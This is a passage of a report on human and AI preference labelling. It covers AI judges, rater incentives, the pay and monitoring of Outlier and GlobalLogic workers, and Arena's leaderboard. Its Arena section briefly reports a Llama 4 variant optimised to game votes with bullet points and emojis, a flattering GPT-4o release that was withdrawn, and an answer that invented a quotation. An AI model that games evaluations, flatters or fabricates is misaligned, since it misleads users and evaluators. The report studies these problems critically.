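The new data improved the reward models substantially, but the most accurate one improved the language model least. The multilingual reward model was much less biased towards long answers. When the wrong answer was longer than the right one, its accuracy fell by only six points, compared with 25 for the English one. GPT-4 Turbo, another AI model, scores the answers in MT Bench. If it favours long answers, training with a reward model that has the same bias would raise a language model's score. Human comparisons of the finished models would have shown whether people had the same preferences.

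### AI judges and written rubrics

Many developers no longer need a person to judge each comparison. NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* mentions two 2023 datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, in which GPT-4 judged the responses. The paper objects that GPT-4 prefers its own answers and that OpenAI's terms can restrict commercial use of the labels.

In *TaP*, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 to label about 262,000 samples in Chinese, 15 times the size of a human-ranked dataset. GPT-4 scored each pair of answers on four qualities, then scored them again in the opposite order, because AI judges tend to favour one position.

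On 300 test pairs, three PhD students agreed with one another 77% to 80% of the time. Six AI judges agreed with one another about 90% to 96% of the time, but with the students only 74% to 90%. Judges can agree because they share leanings, so their higher agreement doesn't mean they are more accurate. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), five AI judges scored items from three benchmarks that already had human labels, before and after another model clarified the scoring instructions. The clearer instructions increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with the human labels.

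AI judges can also check human labels. *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. The best method overall deleted a pair when most of a group of six reward models disagreed with the human label. On Anthropic's data, this raised the trained model's average score from 6.0 to 7.3. Reversing suspicious labels instead of deleting the pairs often gave worse results than no cleaning, as did deleting pairs from HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset, based on GPT-4o's judgement alone. However, these scores come from another reward model, which may favour the same responses as the six used for cleaning.

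Rubrics, written lists of criteria for marking an answer, have become the main alternative to preferences. *JudgmentBench* (2026) calls rubrics and preferences "the two dominant forms of supervision" for tasks whose answers nobody can easily check. For example, a lawyer might write that a good contract summary names both parties and gives the termination date, and an AI judge can then apply these criteria to thousands of summaries.

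In some of these systems, people still make comparisons, but they make fewer and at an earlier stage. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 raters chose between pairs of research reports and gave a short reason for each choice. The researchers used these choices to train a model to write rubrics. They deliberately didn't tell raters how to weigh accuracy against coverage, because they wanted to learn how people make that trade-off. Raters couldn't choose a tie, so some of their choices may not reflect a real preference.

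Wang and colleagues pointed out that in 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, even though they had the strongest models. This is good evidence that expert judgement was still worth paying for, but it doesn't show how many pairwise choices the companies bought, because specialists can also write rubrics, model answers and test problems.

### Paying for care that the buyer can't see

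Anyone who pays for judgements faces what economists call a principal-agent problem. The buyer (the principal) wants careful work, but only the rater (the agent) knows how carefully they worked. Careful reading takes effort, and a guess looks the same in the data as a considered choice. The finished model's performance doesn't show whether a particular rater was careful either, since it depends on thousands of raters and much else.

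Checking raters' preferences is a weak way to detect guessing, because attentive raters also disagree. If 30% of attentive raters prefer B to A, and a guesser chooses B 50% of the time, then choosing B multiplies the odds that a rater was guessing by only 1.7. On a question that attentive raters get right 98% of the time, a wrong answer multiplies those odds by 25.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, propose checking raters by asking them the same question twice instead of comparing their answers with an expert's. This can work better because raters with unusual taste can still answer consistently. However, repeating a question doesn't distinguish ambivalent raters from careless ones.

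The companion work by Liu and colleagues studies a simple contract in which everyone gets a base payment and those who pass a test on hidden gold-standard questions also get a bonus. The base payment persuades people to accept the job, but only the bonus gives them a reason to be careful.

Here is an example with invented figures. A batch has 100 comparisons, ten of which are gold-standard questions. Reading the whole batch carefully costs the rater effort worth $12 to them, and guessing costs nothing. An attentive rater gets each gold-standard question right 98% of the time and a guesser 50% of the time. The bonus is $15, and the rater cares only about the average outcome:

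gain from the bonus = $15 × P(pass) − $12 × share of the batch read carefully

| Share read carefully | Chance of 9 or more right | Gain | Chance of 7 or more right | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | $0.16 | 17% | $2.58 |
| 65% | 41% | −$1.60 | 90% | $5.69 |
| all | 98% | $2.76 | nearly 100% | $3.00 |

With a pass mark of nine, a $15 bonus is enough to make careful work worthwhile. Full care takes $12 of effort and raises the chance of passing by about 97 percentage points over pure guessing, so the bonus has to be at least $12.33 for full care to be the better choice. With a pass mark of seven and the same $15 bonus, the rater does best by reading about 65% of the batch and guessing the rest.

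The example also shows why gold-standard questions need near-certain answers. If the buyer used ordinary pairs with a 70% majority and kept the pass mark at nine, only 15% of fully attentive raters would pass and receive the bonus. The buyer would have to raise the bonus to about $87 to make careful rating worthwhile.

The questions must also look like the rest of the work. A rater who can recognise them can read only those ten and label the other 90 at random. That costs $1.20 of effort and leaves a gain of $13.56, far more than honest work does.

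Adding more gold-standard questions helps more slowly than it would if raters' effort were fixed, because raters adjust to the test. Once a longer test makes a careful rater nearly certain to pass, that rater can put in slightly less effort and still pass. Liu and colleagues prove that the buyer's loss, compared with the ideal case in which effort is visible, shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of test questions. Going from ten questions to 100 therefore cuts the loss by a factor of about 4.5. If pay instead rises smoothly with the test score, *How Humans Help LLMs* shows that the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so the same increase cuts it by a factor of ten. Both results assume that raters can choose any level of effort and dislike risk.

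### The Prolific experiment

To find suitable questions, Liu and colleagues used a reward model to select the pairs it was most certain about. On most of six preference datasets, the model's choice matched the existing label for more than 90% of the tenth of pairs it was most certain about. The researchers suggest that experts check the selection and that a buyer use at least a few tens of questions, since raters can game a small set more easily.

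They tested this with 90 people on Prolific, a site where researchers recruit participants. Each person chose the safer answer in each of nine pairs. Two of the pairs were gold-standard questions, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base payment. For 45 people, these two pairs looked like the others, while for the other 45 they included an added sentence stating which answer to select.

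| Type of test question | Accuracy on the other seven: passed | Accuracy on the other seven: failed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| looks ordinary | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| tells the rater what to select | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

As the theory predicts, the difference is larger for ordinary-looking questions, but the evidence is weak. With seven answers per person and 45 people per group, the gap between 11.1 and 7.0 has a standard error of at least five points, so it could easily be due to chance.

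The instructed questions had another defect. In one, the sentence told people to select an answer that explained how to humiliate a former partner online, although the task was to choose the safer answer. Someone who compared the two answers carefully but overlooked the sentence would have failed.

Both groups could earn the same bonus, so the experiment doesn't test whether a bonus makes people more careful. Testing that would need a third group with the same hidden questions and a fixed payment.

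## Outlier and GlobalLogic: the pay and conditions of hired raters

OpenAI and NVIDIA both found raters through Scale AI. In such arrangements, the supplier largely decides what raters earn, how long they may spend on a task and who loses access to the work. Scale runs a platform called Outlier for independent contractors. Google has instead relied on GlobalLogic, a Hitachi subsidiary that employs raters in the United States and assigns them to Google's products.

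### From the laboratory to the rater

Two reporters contacted more than 200 data workers for AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* and interviewed over 50, who worked for Outlier and its competitors. One of them, a British man called John, answered an Outlier advertisement in December 2024, shortly before starting a PhD in literature. He asked AI systems questions and judged the answers for correctness, conciseness and suitability. A contributor in India compared two models' answers to the same prompt.

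Outlier's contributors would not normally know which client wanted their judgements. Outlier gives clients and projects code names such as Cabbage Patch and Jellyfish Rubrics, and contributors sign non-disclosure agreements. One told the reporters that "it's strictly forbidden to discuss our suspicions". The reporters saw an internal document that lists Google as a client. The privacy group noyb, in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, also names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic and the US government, and says Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers.

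GlobalLogic's raters knew they were working for Google, but there could be even more companies in between. *The Human Workforce Behind AI Wants a Union* (Fraizer, 2025) describes how Ricardo Levario, who had worked in elementary schools for almost a decade, became one of GlobalLogic's first 25 "super raters" after a recruiter sent him a cryptic LinkedIn message. Most super raters have a master's degree or a doctorate. Levario often graded and rewrote AI answers, or drafted detailed instructions for training Google's products. By that summer GlobalLogic was hiring up to 20 people a week, and it brought in staffing agencies to find more. Raters hired that way worked for an agency, which supplied GlobalLogic, which supplied Google.

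Google and its raters disagree about what the ratings are used for. Futurism's *AI Grunt Work* quotes a Google statement that ratings help it measure how well its systems work but "do not directly impact our algorithms or models". According to the extract on Slashdot, internal documents seen by Wired suggested that GlobalLogic was using its raters to train a system that would rate answers automatically. Google's statement also doesn't rule out indirect effects. If Google tests two versions of its Gemini chatbot and releases the one that raters prefer, their judgements have changed the product without entering its training data.

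### What an hour pays

Published pay figures vary widely, partly because some count only paid time and others include training and meetings. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’* gives the lowest rate for Google work, from 2023, when contractors at Appen and Accenture were checking answers from Bard, Gemini's predecessor. Android Headlines' *Google Reportedly Lays Off Hundreds of AI Workers Amid Labor Rights Disputes* gives the highest.

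| Rater | Reported pay per hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Outlier, Britain, starting rate | $15 | AlgorithmWatch |
| Outlier, including unpaid time | about $4 (Portugal), under $5 (US), $7 (Germany) | AlgorithmWatch |
| Bard raters at Appen and Accenture | as little as $14 | Popular Science |
| GlobalLogic, generalist | from $16 | Fraizer |
| GlobalLogic, super rater | $20 or more | Fraizer |
| Super raters, best paid | up to $32 | Android Headlines |
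| Similar work through a subcontractor | as little as $18 | Android Headlines |

The second row contains one worker's estimate for each country, so it doesn't show that Outlier pays Germans more than Americans. The row also shows how much unpaid time can lower an hourly rate. In three months, John did about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. At $15 per paid hour, he earned $540 for 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which was below the British minimum wage. He also spent two hours preparing for a project that never started. An earlier study of platform workers in the Global South, which AlgorithmWatch quotes, found that they averaged 22.7 hours a week, with about a third of those hours unpaid.

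The time limits can be harsher still. Contributors who need longer than the allotted time can give up or continue at a lower rate, and on some projects they get nothing if they haven't finished when the overtime runs out. As an invented example, suppose a task pays $20 for the first hour and half that rate for up to 30 minutes more. Someone who takes the full 90 minutes earns $25, or $16.67 an hour, but someone who needs 91 minutes earns nothing. An American teacher with a PhD described almost exactly this situation. The teacher had reworked a document for two hours and fixed one of two faults that the system flagged, but couldn't find the other and faced zero pay when the time ran out.

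GlobalLogic's staff had steadier hours but few of the benefits of a permanent job. The company classified Levario as temporary for a year, so he got no paid time off or holiday pay. It offered him a small raise with his promotion, but 70% of the others promoted got none. Subcontracted raters made about two-thirds of what their colleagues did after the agencies took their cut.

### Monitoring, suspension and empty queues

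Outlier's contributors can lose their income without being dismissed, because there may be no tasks. A contributor in Portugal sometimes got an email at about 1 a.m. announcing new tasks and woke up to find them gone. A student in Germany got tasks once a week.

Raters can also lose their accounts. The contributor in India worked about five hours a day for three days and expected $20 to $30. Instead, they received an email saying they had breached company policy, and Outlier suspended the account. "I was paid nothing at all," the contributor said. Fraizer reports that people at GlobalLogic learned they had lost their jobs when their logins failed on a Monday morning.

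Software makes some of these decisions. *The people training AI say they're being surveilled* (Popular AI, 2026) examined Outlier's published rules, under which Scale may capture a contributor's screen about once a minute on monitored projects, including other tabs and private notifications. Scale deletes ordinary captures after seven days unless it selects them for an investigation. An automated detection can lead to suspension or withheld pay, in severe cases based on a single capture.

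On 27 October 2026 noyb filed five complaints against Scale with data protection authorities in France, Italy, the Netherlands and Austria. noyb objected to third-party trackers on the site, to repeated identity checks that use facial video, and to Scale's failure to answer four contributors who asked for their data. Scale rejected the allegations the next day. It said it discloses its practices, contributors agree to them, and the checks prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and keep payments accurate. As of early November no regulator had found wrongdoing.

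Scale's point about agreement is weaker than it sounds. Its own screen-monitoring notice says that, under European privacy law, the company relies on "legitimate interests" rather than consent. That legal ground requires weighing the company's needs against the worker's rights. Contributors may refuse monitoring and stay on Outlier, but they can't do paid work on projects that require it.

The point about fraud is stronger. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European Outlier accounts. A laboratory that pays for the judgements of people in Britain or Germany may therefore be getting someone else's, and attention tests would not reveal it, because a person who buys an account can still rate carefully. Some identity check seems justified, but it is less clear that the check needs trackers linked to TikTok and Facebook.

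### The wage cases against Scale and Surge

In December 2024 Steve McKinney, a former contributor, sued Scale in San Francisco. According to New England Biz Law Update's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), McKinney alleged that Scale recruited people with promises of $25 to $40 an hour and then used algorithms to reduce or deny their pay. The central claim was that contributors were employees, entitled to the minimum wage, overtime and breaks.

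California presumes that a worker is an employee unless the company proves all of the following:

- the worker is free from the company's control
- the work falls outside the company's usual business
- the worker runs an independent business of the same kind

The second condition looks very hard for Scale to meet, since selling labelled data is its business. The first is awkward for Scale because the timers, screenshots and detailed instructions that may help to keep labels accurate are also evidence of control. A supplier that leaves its raters alone has a stronger case that they are contractors, but it is less able to tell whether they are paying attention.

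Scale disputed the claims and settled for $12.5 million, so no court decided them, according to *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million* by King & Siegel, a law firm that represents workers in such cases. The court has given the settlement preliminary approval. The fund covers people who worked as contributors while living in California between 10 December 2020 and 28 February 2026, so John and the contributor in India would get nothing. King & Siegel mentions thousands of workers. If there were 10,000, the average payment would be $1,250 before lawyers' fees.

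Another suit against Scale, from October 2024, concerned more than 500 workers whose contracts allegedly ended without the 60 days' notice that the law requires. Gazetteer SF, a local news site, reported a later suit by a woman who said that Scale's software didn't count her meetings and phone calls as working time. It also reported that the US Department of Labor had dropped its investigation of Scale, though this doesn't mean that the department cleared the company.

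Surge AI, a competitor, faces much the same accusation. Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025) dates the case to 20 May 2025 and names Meta and OpenAI among Surge's clients. The plaintiffs allege that Surge deliberately misclassified its annotators and gained a "major windfall in labor costs". *AI Taskers and Trainers*, a page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, Clarkson Law Firm, lists claims for unpaid training, overtime and expenses, but no ruling or settlement.

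### Disturbing material

The best-known reports of harm to AI workers concern people who label abusive content to train filters, not people who choose which of two answers they prefer. In 2023 Time reported that OpenAI had paid contractors in Kenya, who worked for a company called Sama, less than $2 an hour to identify violent and abusive content. Sama's workers also moderated posts for Facebook, and some sued its parent company, Meta, after developing post-traumatic stress disorder.

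Judging outputs can expose people to the same material, though. Anthropic's workers had to provoke a model into bad behaviour before they chose between its replies. *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)* (Casilli, 2025) reproduces a Guardian investigation in which Rachael Sawyer, a technical writer from Texas, describes being recruited through LinkedIn for a job with a vague writing title. At GlobalLogic, she worked on filtering hateful and violent content, including child sexual abuse material. The company later sent her a waiver acknowledging that the work could harm her mental health. She refused to sign it, and nothing else about the job changed.

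In *Schuster v. Scale AI*, filed on 17 January 2025, six Outlier contractors alleged severe psychological harm from "deeply unsettling, often traumatic" content, according to ClassAction.org's *Outlier AI Taskers File Class Action Lawsuit*. King & Siegel says they had to write prompts about violence and abuse without adequate safeguards. Scale disputed this too. The $12.5 million settlement is for wage claims, and King & Siegel gives no outcome for the six contractors' case. In April 2026, The Guardian (2026) was still reporting complaints from Outlier workers about disturbing content and about tasks that used strangers' social media profiles.

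### The dismissals at GlobalLogic

On 21 January 2025 Levario and other members of the Alphabet Workers Union sent a survey about pay and conditions to all 1,800 of their colleagues through the company's chat channels. Two weeks later GlobalLogic banned using those channels during working hours. At a staff meeting, a manager said raters could still chat about films, books, food and pets, but that money and days off weren't really "work-appropriate".

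Under US labour law, a company that lets staff discuss other things at work must let them discuss working conditions too. Levario filed a whistleblower complaint with Hitachi the day after the meeting. GlobalLogic's head of human resources replied at 8:59 on Monday morning, and the company had fired him by one o'clock. He says the company accused him of breaking its "social spaces" policy, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. Union membership then tripled. GlobalLogic later fired a second super rater, Michael Bailey, after he shared a recording of his disciplinary meeting in a private union chat.

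The union told Fortune (2025) that Alphabet, Google's parent, should make sure its suppliers respect workers' rights. Google told Fraizer that the raters "are employees of Hitachi, not Alphabet" and that Hitachi is responsible for their conditions. GlobalLogic declined to comment. In January 2025 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal body that handles such disputes, ruled that Google was a joint employer of another group of contractors, but a court nullified the decision in April.

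Levario and Bailey both complained to the board. When Fraizer wrote in May 2025, the board had too few members to decide anything. Outlook Business, reporting after that summer's layoffs, mentions the complaints but no ruling.

In August 2025 more than 200 contractors on Google's AI products lost their jobs in at least two rounds of layoffs, according to a Wired report that AI News republished as *Hundreds of Google AI Workers Were Fired Amid Fight Over Working Conditions* (2025). HR Grapevine's *Google AI contractors fired amid work conditions dispute* (2025) reports that some of them called the layoffs part of an effort to silence protest. The timing makes retaliation a serious possibility in Levario's case, but it is much harder to infer from the August layoffs. GlobalLogic had already shrunk from 1,800 raters to about 1,400 between January and May, and the automatic rating system was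 another reason it needed fewer people.

### Is the bargain fair?

In a reply quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable*, Scale defended its platforms as offering "flexible, on-demand earning opportunities" to people who choose when and how much they work. Many workers value this. AlgorithmWatch found that the work attracted single mothers and people caring for elderly relatives, and a researcher recalled one woman who listed all its difficulties and then added, "I know that I'm free." Even the US survey by two labour groups, Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, includes a section on how much workers value flexible and accessible work.

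The pay can also be higher than other local pay. An AI trainer at Mindy Support, another supplier, said the pay was above their country's minimum wage, but there was too little work to live on. Outlier's figures suggest the same problem. Its general manager said tens of thousands of people had earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. If that means 50,000 people and $300 million, they averaged $6,000 each. The general manager's headcount also suggests that most of the 900,000 people noyb counts earn little or nothing in a given year, although the two counts come from different dates.

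Evidence from poorer countries is worse for Scale, though much of it concerns labelling rather than preferences. The Dutch research group SOMO cites workers in the Philippines who labelled data for Google's self-driving cars through Scale and reported earning less than the legal minimum. Fairwork, a project that grades employers, gave Scale's Remotasks platform one point out of ten, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Scale replied that its pay system was "continually improving" and that late payments were "exceedingly rare". Kenyan workers said their wages and bonuses started well and then fell. Scale is not unusual, since none of the 15 platforms in a study described in Outsource Accelerator's *Oxford report highlights poor conditions for AI gig workers* met basic standards of fair work.

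Being better than other local jobs is a low standard where those jobs are bad. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), a report from Germany's development agency, attributes the spread of data work in Asia and Africa partly to high youth unemployment and weak regulation. In the American survey, only 23% of workers had health insurance from their employer, and 36% believed they were training AI to replace their own jobs. A union helped run that survey, so people with grievances may have been more likely to answer.

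Critics often compare these wages with how much the companies are worth. Meta's investment in 2025 valued Scale at over $29 billion. The gap is striking, but the valuation also reflects Scale's contracts, its software and investors' hopes, so it doesn't settle what a rater's judgement is worth. The case against unpaid time seems stronger to me. A platform could offer the same flexible hours while paying people for training and for tasks that take longer than it estimated, instead of withholding all their pay for those tasks.

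### What the clock does to the labels

A rater who runs out of time on a comparison can still click an answer, unlike one who runs out of time while rewriting a document and has nothing to submit. Time limits on comparisons therefore tend to produce guesses rather than missing labels, and the buyer sees a full set of labels whether or not raters guessed.

Raters who run out of time can distort the results more by using a shortcut than by guessing at random. Suppose attentive raters prefer answer A 90% of the time, but one in five raters runs out of time. If the hurried raters guess, A gets 82% of the votes. If A is the shorter answer and they all pick the longer one because it looks more thorough, A gets 72%. The distortion is probably worst for long, technical answers, which take the most reading.

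Raters have warned about time pressure. In May 2023 an Appen contractor wrote to the US Congress that the pace of work would make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Another of Google's raters, who had to edit answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer while under pressure to work faster, imagined a newly diagnosed person sitting in a car and searching for the information she was editing. These accounts describe working conditions but don't measure how much time pressure harms the raters' work. A supplier could measure that quite easily by giving the same pairs to randomly chosen groups of raters with different time limits.

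Fear of removal can distort even careful work. Suppose 70% of raters prefer A, and the company checks each rater against a randomly chosen colleague. A rater who prefers B and reports it will match the colleague 30% of the time, but one who prefers B and clicks A will match 70% of the time. If everyone who prefers B clicks A, the company records perfect agreement even though 30% of raters prefer B.

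How much this happens depends on what the supplier counts as an error. According to Fraizer, GlobalLogic expects its content moderators to be 97% accurate and discourages them from asking one another many questions. That may be reasonable where a written policy settles the answer, but it would be unreasonable for preferences, since OpenAI's InstructGPT raters agreed with one another only 73% of the time. Hidden gold-standard questions avoid this problem if their answers are nearly certain.

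Replacing raters with software doesn't remove these errors either, because an automatic rater trained on hurried or fearful judgements will repeat them, and far more consistently than the people it replaced did.

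## Arena and compar:IA: free chat in return for votes

Arena gives visitors free use of the leading AI models, rather than wages, and asks them to vote on which of two answers is better. It began as a student project at the University of California, Berkeley, opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, and later became LMArena and then Arena. Its chief executive, Anastasios Angelopoulos, said the company competes "for the same dollar" as Scale AI and Surge AI, according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026). The French government runs a similar service, compar:IA, to collect preferences in French and publish them.

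### A battle between two unnamed models

In a battle, the user types any prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user can pick either answer, declare a tie, say that both are bad, or leave without voting. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the models' names appear immediately after the vote, and the site then draws new models for the next battle. Users can also choose two models by name to compare, but those votes don't count towards the rankings, since people might vote for a favourite brand.

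Seeing the models' names is a small reward for voting, and an impatient visitor can get it by clicking on either answer. Arena visitors lose nothing by clicking carelessly, unlike Pick-a-Pic visitors, who could lose a picture they liked.

Arena also has leaderboards for making and editing images and videos. Someone who asks for a lighthouse in a storm gets one picture from each of two hidden generators and votes in the same way. Because Arena draws new generators after each vote, one strong picture can't win a series of comparisons, as it could on Pick-a-Pic. Votes on edited images are harder to interpret, because the two models can make different mistakes and the vote doesn't record which one mattered more. If a user asks for a red coat instead of a blue one, one model may get the colour right but alter the person's face, while the other leaves the face alone but makes the coat pink.

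### From votes to a rating

Arena fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes, giving each AI model one score that covers all its answers. The scores follow the scale used for chess players:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d = score of A − score of B

A 100-point lead means that A should win 64% of the votes, and a 10-point lead means 51%.

A plain win rate would penalise models for meeting strong opponents. Suppose A wins half its battles against the best model on the site, and B wins 60% of its battles against the worst. B has the higher win rate, but A will have a much higher fitted score if enough other battles connect the two models.

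The scores are only as precise as the number of votes allows. For a model facing opponents of about its own strength, the 95% margin of error is roughly

margin = 680 / √(number of votes)

Arena lists a model once it has at least 1,000 votes, when the margin of error is about 22 points either way. That range can cover several places on the leaderboard, so Arena publishes a "rank spread" beside each model's rank, showing the best and worst places it could hold given the margins of error.

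### Voters who choose themselves

LMArena argued that its votes are high-quality because they come from genuine interest rather than payment. The argument has some merit because voters, as on Pick-a-Pic, judge answers to their own prompts and can skip a pair if they have no opinion. Their questions also keep changing, so a developer can't prepare for a fixed test.

But people who ask a question often don't know the answer. Someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can tell which reply is clearer but would have to look up which is correct, while a hired pharmacist could judge both.

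The voters also decide what the models are tested on. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes a user base that leans towards software developers and prompts that include plenty of puzzles and maths problems. It mentions a public sample of 33,000 conversations that has dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The share of prompts in languages other than English also rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, which would have raised the scores of multilingual models even if no model had improved.

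### Long answers, bold text and flattery

Voters who can't check an answer have to judge it by how it reads. Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026) warn in *compar:IA* that people may favour answers that are longer, more confident or more conversational, or that have more emojis, even when the information is no better. They also list flattery among the well-documented influences on preference data. Flattery is a problem beyond leaderboards too. In 2025, OpenAI had to withdraw an overly flattering version of GPT-4o.

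In the best-known example, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 model that it later acknowledged it had optimised for the leaderboard. The ordinary version, Maverick, did much worse, according to The Decoder. When asked the time, the optimised version avoided the question and replied with bullet points, bold text and emojis, according to Surge AI.

Surge also reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, about as often as it would disagree with coin flips. That figure seems too pessimistic to apply to Arena votes in general, because it depends on which votes Surge picked and how it counted ties, and Surge sells paid ratings that compete with Arena's free votes. Its examples are still worth taking seriously. In one, the winning answer made up a line for Dorothy in *The Wizard of Oz*.

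Arena tries to separate style from substance with what it calls style control, an extension of the Bradley-Terry model. The general method adds a term for each measurable feature of style, such as length:

ln(P(A wins) / P(B wins)) = (score of A − score of B) + w × (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)

Here the scores are on the original Bradley-Terry scale, and the weight w is the same for every model. The program can estimate w because answer lengths vary from battle to battle. If A usually beats B but does so less often when B gives the longer answer, some of A's success comes from length.

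Suppose A wins 64% of its battles with B, which corresponds to a total gap of 0.58. If A's answers are typically one unit longer and w is 0.29, length accounts for half of the gap. The adjusted scores then predict that A would win 57% of the time if both models' answers were equally long.

This adjustment works only for features that a program can measure. Detecting unearned praise is much harder than counting words and bullet points, although LMArena has also worked on controlling for sentiment. The adjustment can also overcorrect, because it can't distinguish padding from a necessary warning or a worked example that makes an answer longer.

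### Where the votes go

Arena uses people's prompts and votes for more than its public leaderboard. It periodically publishes some of the data for researchers, including one release of 100,000 conversations with votes. It also shares conversations with developers when it tests their unreleased models.

These tests take place inside ordinary battles. A developer submits a model, which appears under a codename, and Arena collects at least 1,000 votes unless the developer withdraws the model first. Arena then reports the results privately. A developer with five versions of a chatbot can find out which one the public likes best before releasing any. LMArena told users that developers learn from their feedback which phrasing sounds more helpful and "what tone feels more human".

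In September 2025 the company began selling this kind of information through a service called AI Evaluations. Customers get detailed analyses of user feedback, samples of the underlying data for checking the results, and agreed delivery dates. At launch, LMArena had more than three million monthly users, who cast over two million votes a month.

By June 2026, Arena had more than ten million monthly visitors and had collected over 82 million votes and 700 million conversations, according to Angelopoulos in *$100M in eight months*. That is one vote for every eight or nine conversations, partly because users can also chat with a single model, which involves no vote.

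Annualised revenue from AI Evaluations grew from $30 million in December 2025 to $100 million in June 2026. The Next Web notes that customers pay for what they use, so the revenue isn't guaranteed to recur. At the September rate of two million votes a month, $100 million a year would be about $4 a vote, though voting has probably increased since. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Yupp, a rival that gave voters cash rewards, had closed in March.

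Arena now earns money from some of the companies it ranks. At the launch it promised to evaluate all publicly released models by the same method, whatever its commercial interests, and it has published the code that calculates the rankings. Outsiders can rerun that code on the data Arena releases, but they can't check the private tests.

### What users are told

Arena is more open in its legal documents than on its help pages. Unlike Midjourney's terms, Arena's *Privacy Policy* lists votes and ratings as user content. Arena may give this content to AI developers for "evaluating, improving, and developing their products and services". It may also publish data it collects, including personal information, and it warns people not to submit anything they wouldn't want made public.

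In its FAQ, by contrast, Arena says that it de-identifies anything it shares publicly or with developers. Both statements can be true if Arena is more careful than its policy requires, but a user who reads only the FAQ won't learn that Arena reserves the right to publish personal information. The FAQ also isn't clear about what gets published, because Arena says in one answer that it shares conversations in public datasets and in another that it doesn't release full conversation logs.

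Under Arena's *Terms of Use Agreement* (2026), users keep ownership of their prompts and the answers but give the company a perpetual, irrevocable licence to use and earn money from them. Users may not accept any compensation for their votes. This rule protects the rankings from bought votes and also means that only Arena can profit from voting.

### The Leaderboard Illusion

Singh and colleagues examined about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. The researchers disclosed that Cohere, the Canadian AI company that led the study, had entered its own models on the leaderboard. They thought the site favoured large companies.

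Developers could privately test many versions of a model in the arena, publish the one that scored best and never reveal the scores of the others. The researchers found that Meta had 27 unnamed versions there in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 counting the separate leaderboard for models that read images. Google had ten on the main site between January and March, and the researchers found none from academic laboratories.

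To see how much this could help, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a small Cohere model. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models ranked between them. They then submitted two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. They also ran a simulation, but describe its result inconsistently. They report a gain of about 100 points from testing ten versions in one passage, and about 50 points from testing 20 in another.

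Large companies also received more data. The researchers estimated each developer's share from the number of battles its models fought:

| Developer or group | Share of Arena's data |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 20.4% |
| Google | 19.2% |
| all proprietary models, including those two | 61.4% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of battles, compared with 3.3% for the start-up Reka. Companies that ran their own models also saw every prompt sent to those models. Developers whose models ran on someone else's servers could request only 20% of the data from their models' battles.

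This data is useful because prompts recur. Of the prompts that Cohere received through Arena in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January. The researchers trained three copies of a seven-billion-parameter Cohere model, changing only how much of the training data came from Arena. GPT-4o then compared their answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts.

| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
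|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while general knowledge didn't improve, as one would expect if the model had learned to suit the test. But MMLU is a multiple-choice exam, so it can't show whether the model also became better at ordinary conversation outside Arena. Testing the three copies on chat prompts from another site would have shown that.

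The researchers also criticised how Arena retired models. They found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although Arena officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model keeps a score based on old questions. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, removing one model halfway through changed the final ranking when the second kind of task became more common.

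### Arena's reply and the new rules

Arena rejected most of this. It said it had published its policy on testing unreleased models in March 2024, that any developer could submit as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. It objected that the win rates in the training experiment came from an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, not from Arena's voters. It also said open models had 40.9% of the battles, not 8.8%. These two figures differ mostly because they define "open" differently, as the study's figures for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6%.

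Arena estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the scores of the two identical models were within each other's margins of error. A technical response, *Feedback on Figure 7*, argues that the original simulation drew scores from a bell curve, so the gain depended entirely on the width the researchers chose for the curve.

Arena's figure is plausible for identical models. The margin formula implies the following average gains from picking the luckiest of several copies:

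| Identical copies tested | Gain with 1,000 votes each | Gain with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points |
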